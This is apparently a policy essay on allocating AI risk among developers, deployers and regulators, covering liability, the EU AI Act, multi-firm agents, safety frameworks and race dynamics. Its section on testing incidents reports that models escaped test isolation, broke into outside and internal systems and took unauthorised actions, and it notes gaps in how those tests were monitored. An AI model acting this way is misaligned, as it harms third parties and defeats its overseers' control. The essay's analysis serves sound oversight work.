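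Open weights have advantages for risk management. Researchers can examine the model without asking permission, and a hospital that runs its own copy can keep exactly the version it tested, which prevents unexpected updates. Open models also lag behind closed ones by a few months, which gives software makers time to repair flaws found with closed models. But the hospital benefits because it is careful, while the danger comes from other users who are careless or malicious. Since nobody can recall a model after its release, the developer or a public authority has to assess the danger beforehand.

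### Scale: private tolerance and public harm

Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, so a small firm may give the lowest priority to preventing a disaster that would mostly harm others. Even the richest laboratories have this problem if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a laboratory worth $200 billion could spend $300 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $2 billion, but it would reduce the laboratory's own expected losses by at most $200 million, which is less than it costs.

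| Whose loss counts | Largest possible loss | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the precaution | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's | $200 billion | $200 million | $300 million | No |
| Everyone's | $2 trillion | $2 billion | $300 million | Yes |

Strict liability would not change the laboratory's decision, because the laboratory cannot pay more than it has. Insurance might, if an insurer could cover a loss greater than the laboratory's assets, but such a loss would probably bankrupt the insurer as well.

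Tolerances that look reasonable separately can also add up to a risk that nobody would accept. Suppose 10,000 organisations each accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that their AI system contributes to a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

or about one per century. Each risk officer could defend the decision, and none of them would have been asked about the total.

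In aviation, public authorities set the limit on risk. They generally expect makers of large airliners to show that a failure that would cause a catastrophic accident is likely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An airline may be more cautious, but it cannot accept a higher risk for financial reasons.

One defence of letting AI companies set their own risk limits is that the people who run them would suffer in a global catastrophe too, which gives them a personal reason for caution. However, they would receive far more of the profit from taking the risk than most of the people exposed to it. A better defence is that regulators have no reliable figure to impose, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to engineers' records of aircraft part failures. Even so, uncertainty about the right limit is a poor reason to let each company choose its own. A public authority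 could start with requirements that do not need a precise probability, such as secure isolation during dangerous tests.

### Place: harm before there is a deployer

In the bank case, harm begins when a customer-service agent answers a call, but in several incidents in 2026 it began during testing, when there was no deployer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the July attack came mainly from a research model the company never meant to release. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation, and they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

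Google soon disclosed an incident of its own, described in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Meta also reported one, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed further incidents at two outside organisations that were testing its models.

| Developer | Where the test took place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own research systems | Models escaped isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's |
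| OpenAI | Two outside testing partners | Models acted beyond the boundaries of the tests |
| Anthropic | An outside organisation's test environment | In three incidents, models reached real systems because someone had left internet access open by mistake |
| Anthropic | Britain's AI Security Institute | A model with deliberate internet access took unauthorised actions |
| Google | Its own tests | A model accessed the systems of three real companies |

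Banks and hospitals could not have prevented these incidents through triage, because none of them was using the system. Several incidents involved outside testers, whom most schemes for dividing responsibility between developers and deployers leave out. One of these testers was a government institute, so moving dangerous tests from companies to public bodies would not remove the risk.

The best reply to this objection is that a laboratory can have its own local risk function, whose staff are close to the tests and can stop them within minutes. But OpenAI's account shows how such a function can fail. In late May, a team there saw signs of unauthorised internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise the significance of what was happening, and the tests resumed. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only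 reviewed a sample of records afterwards, and it admits that the main gap in its precautions was third-party evaluations.

European law covers some of this work, but experts disagree about how much. The Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. Andrš (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they use only in-house is outside the AI Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around putting products on the market, and that lawyers do not yet agree on how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release.

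The available remedies suit models on the market better than experimental ones. Since 2 August 2026, Jahangir reports, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with tools that range from requests for information to fines. It can also ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but that achieves little if the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut down one model and is now using another. Pandit wants regulators to specify the precautions they could demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until a developer has dealt with the safety problem.

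### Agents that act across several firms

Now suppose that the bank's agent, besides talking to a caller, uses another company's tool to look up the customer's current address, orders a card and books a delivery with a courier's agent. The tool returns an old address, and the courier's agent lets a stranger redirect the parcel and steal the card. Each system may have worked within its own rules.

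Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act is poorly suited to AI agents. Its division of duties assumes that each company can manage a product whose risks stay fairly stable. But an agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and other systems around it, and can change after the sale. They call the result a "many-hands problem", in which no company has a full view of the risk or full responsibility for it.

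Firms like the one that supplies the address tool are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, even though their tools can determine what an agent is able to do. For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts to make such suppliers share information. The stolen-card agent is probably not high-risk, so the bank and its software firm would have to negotiate that contract without being able to rely on the Act.

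Serious incidents are also harder to report. Providers must report one once they can establish a causal link to their system, but in the delivery case, the bank, the tool supplier and the courier would each hold part of the evidence, and each could reasonably doubt that its system was the cause. Reed and colleagues add that an agent may recruit other AI systems as assistants, including untrustworthy ones, so the bank might not know which companies to ask.

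The bank also cannot test every combination of agents. If 2,000 firms each run one agent, there are 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 possible pairs, and chains of three or more add to that total. Testing the bank's agent on its own, however thoroughly, covers none of these combinations.

Card payment networks suggest that firms can manage risk across company boundaries. Their rules settle which bank or merchant bears the loss from a disputed payment, even when the two have never dealt directly. A network of agents could similarly require every agent to identify its deployer, record its actions and obey a common signal to stop. But card payments are standardised, and a network can expel a member that breaks the rules. Agents can take many more kinds of action, often over the open internet, which has no operator with that power.

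Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already provide under the Act. This would help officials notice when incidents at several firms had a common cause. But the bank would still need technical controls that the companies had agreed on in advance to stop the courier's agent.

### What laboratories promised and what they did

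Deployers cannot control some risks, so much depends on the laboratories' own rules. A frontier safety framework is a laboratory's published plan for managing catastrophic risks. It typically specifies the dangerous capabilities the laboratory tests for, the level at which each requires stronger safeguards, and the people who decide whether to proceed.

The EU code of practice requires signatories with the most capable models to say in these frameworks who holds four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The scheme resembles the three lines of defence in a bank, with oversight added. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. That requirement could matter more than the job titles,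 since a safety team without computing power cannot test a frontier model.

Reviewers have found the frameworks weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Companies generally failed to set numerical risk tolerances, to say which capabilities would make them pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks. A company can say what would make it pause without having accident statistics, though developers can object that older industries have much better data for setting numerical limits.

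Those scores measure documents, and the laboratories' conduct has been mixed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety document for the model until about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google denied the accusation. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to send the EU a required report about an incident in May 2026, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

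In April 2026, before its incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of them and repaired those before using them again. After the summer's incidents, it paused its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These pauses took time that the companies could have spent on new models. But most of them came after the damage, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume.

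Competition weakens developers' safety promises. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because its competitors were pressing ahead.

An example shows why a laboratory might do this even if its managers care about safety. Two laboratories can each release a model now or test it for another month. The invented figures show the effect on one laboratory's profit in millions of dollars, including the expected cost of accidents.

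| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory waits | −20 | −200 |
| Laboratory releases now | +130 | −50 |

Each laboratory does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and each loses $50 million. If both had waited, each would have lost only $20 million. Both would gain from an agreement to wait, but each would also gain from secretly breaking it, so they need a way to check compliance.

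Anthropic describes two kinds of pacing. One company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but preventing a race across the industry takes coordination that others can verify. Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up, and Soares reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Sceptics may suspect companies of wanting to protect their lead. That is a reason to let public authorities set the terms, since rivals that agree among themselves to slow down could also use the agreement to keep prices high or newcomers out.

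A laboratory's best argument for refusing to stop alone is that a less careful competitor would then take the lead. This can be true, but every laboratory can make the same argument, and none has to prove that its competitor is less careful.

### Four alternatives for frontier risk

Proposals for handling these risks differ mainly in who would set the limits and who would check compliance.

| Arrangement | What it would improve | Main difficulty |
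|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties on developers | Covers testing and dangerous capabilities, which deployers cannot see | Officials need the skill to check what developers tell them |
| Licences or approved evaluators | Lets a public authority decide how much risk is acceptable | Reviews may take longer than the interval between models |
| International agreement | Reduces the advantage of racing ahead | Countries must agree, and be able to detect cheating |
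| Deployers handle risks of use; developers and governments handle catastrophic risks | Gives each party the risks it can see and control | Some risks cross the boundary |

Heavier duties on developers would build on the EU's systemic-risk rules and the California and New York laws. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other groups, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking evaluation results and the amount of computing power a company used. Without that capacity, a stricter law might mainly add declarations that the EU cannot verify.

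Verification requires people whom governments struggle to hire. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units that also had many other tasks. They put basic pay for its senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR. The AI Office will have difficulty checking the laboratories' work if it cannot compete with another public body for staff, though it doesn't need to match the laboratories' salaries.

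Licensing would go further by requiring permission before a developer trains or releases a powerful model. If five laboratories each submitted six models a year and each review took 90 days, an average of about seven reviews (30 × 90 / 365) would be under way at once. With 15 specialists on each review, the authority would need about 110, nearly as many people as the whole AI Office employed. Each review would also last twice as long as the average interval between one leading model and the next in early 2026.

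An authority could avoid much of the delay by licensing the laboratory instead of each model, much as supervisors authorise a bank and then inspect it continually. The laboratory could release ordinary updates without seeking approval, but could lose its licence if it hid an incident or failed to contain its tests. The licence would also cover experiments, which a check before release would miss. It could still protect large companies from new competitors that cannot afford to qualify.

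Approved evaluators could do some of the checking. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the qualifications and independence they should have. The AI Office is also seeking expert advice on evaluators who work inside developers, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*. Approval would help only if developers could no longer choose a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one.

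An international agreement addresses competition most directly. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that the open letter supports Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hopes to discuss global rules with the newly elected US Congress but says this will take time.

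Closed models have only a short lead over open ones, which limits what a narrower agreement could achieve. If only the American laboratories stopped for a year, Chinese open-weight models that were four to seven months behind could overtake theirs, unless the Chinese developers depend on copying American advances. A pause of a few weeks to fix a known weakness would carry much less of this risk. A longer pause would probably need China's participation and some way to monitor large computing centres.

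Under the fourth arrangement, the bank would manage the risks of its card agent through permissions, identity checks and a means to switch it off. The laboratory would test for dangerous capabilities, contain its experiments and decide whether a model's weights were safe to release. Governments would set the limit on catastrophic risk and check that the laboratory kept to it. This division fits the narrower duty that some critics of model-centred governance want for deployers. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, experts gave developers and governments the main responsibility for most risks.

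This arrangement does best on the four tests because it leaves local staff responsible for problems they can notice and correct quickly, and relieves them of those they cannot see or afford to fix. Its serious weakness is that the same problem can count as either kind. A model's tendency to give in to persistent callers is a problem of use at one bank, but a systemic risk if thousands of firms share the model. A developer could avoid responsibility by calling a failure misuse, and a deployer could do so by blaming the model.

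Deployers also influence some catastrophic risks. An electricity company that lets an agent control part of the grid creates a danger that the model's developer may not know about. The company would have to remain responsible for the powers it gives the agent, even if the developer and the government answer for the model's general capabilities. Deployers and developers would have to warn each other about failures and updates, and a public body would have to combine reports from firms that do not talk to one another.
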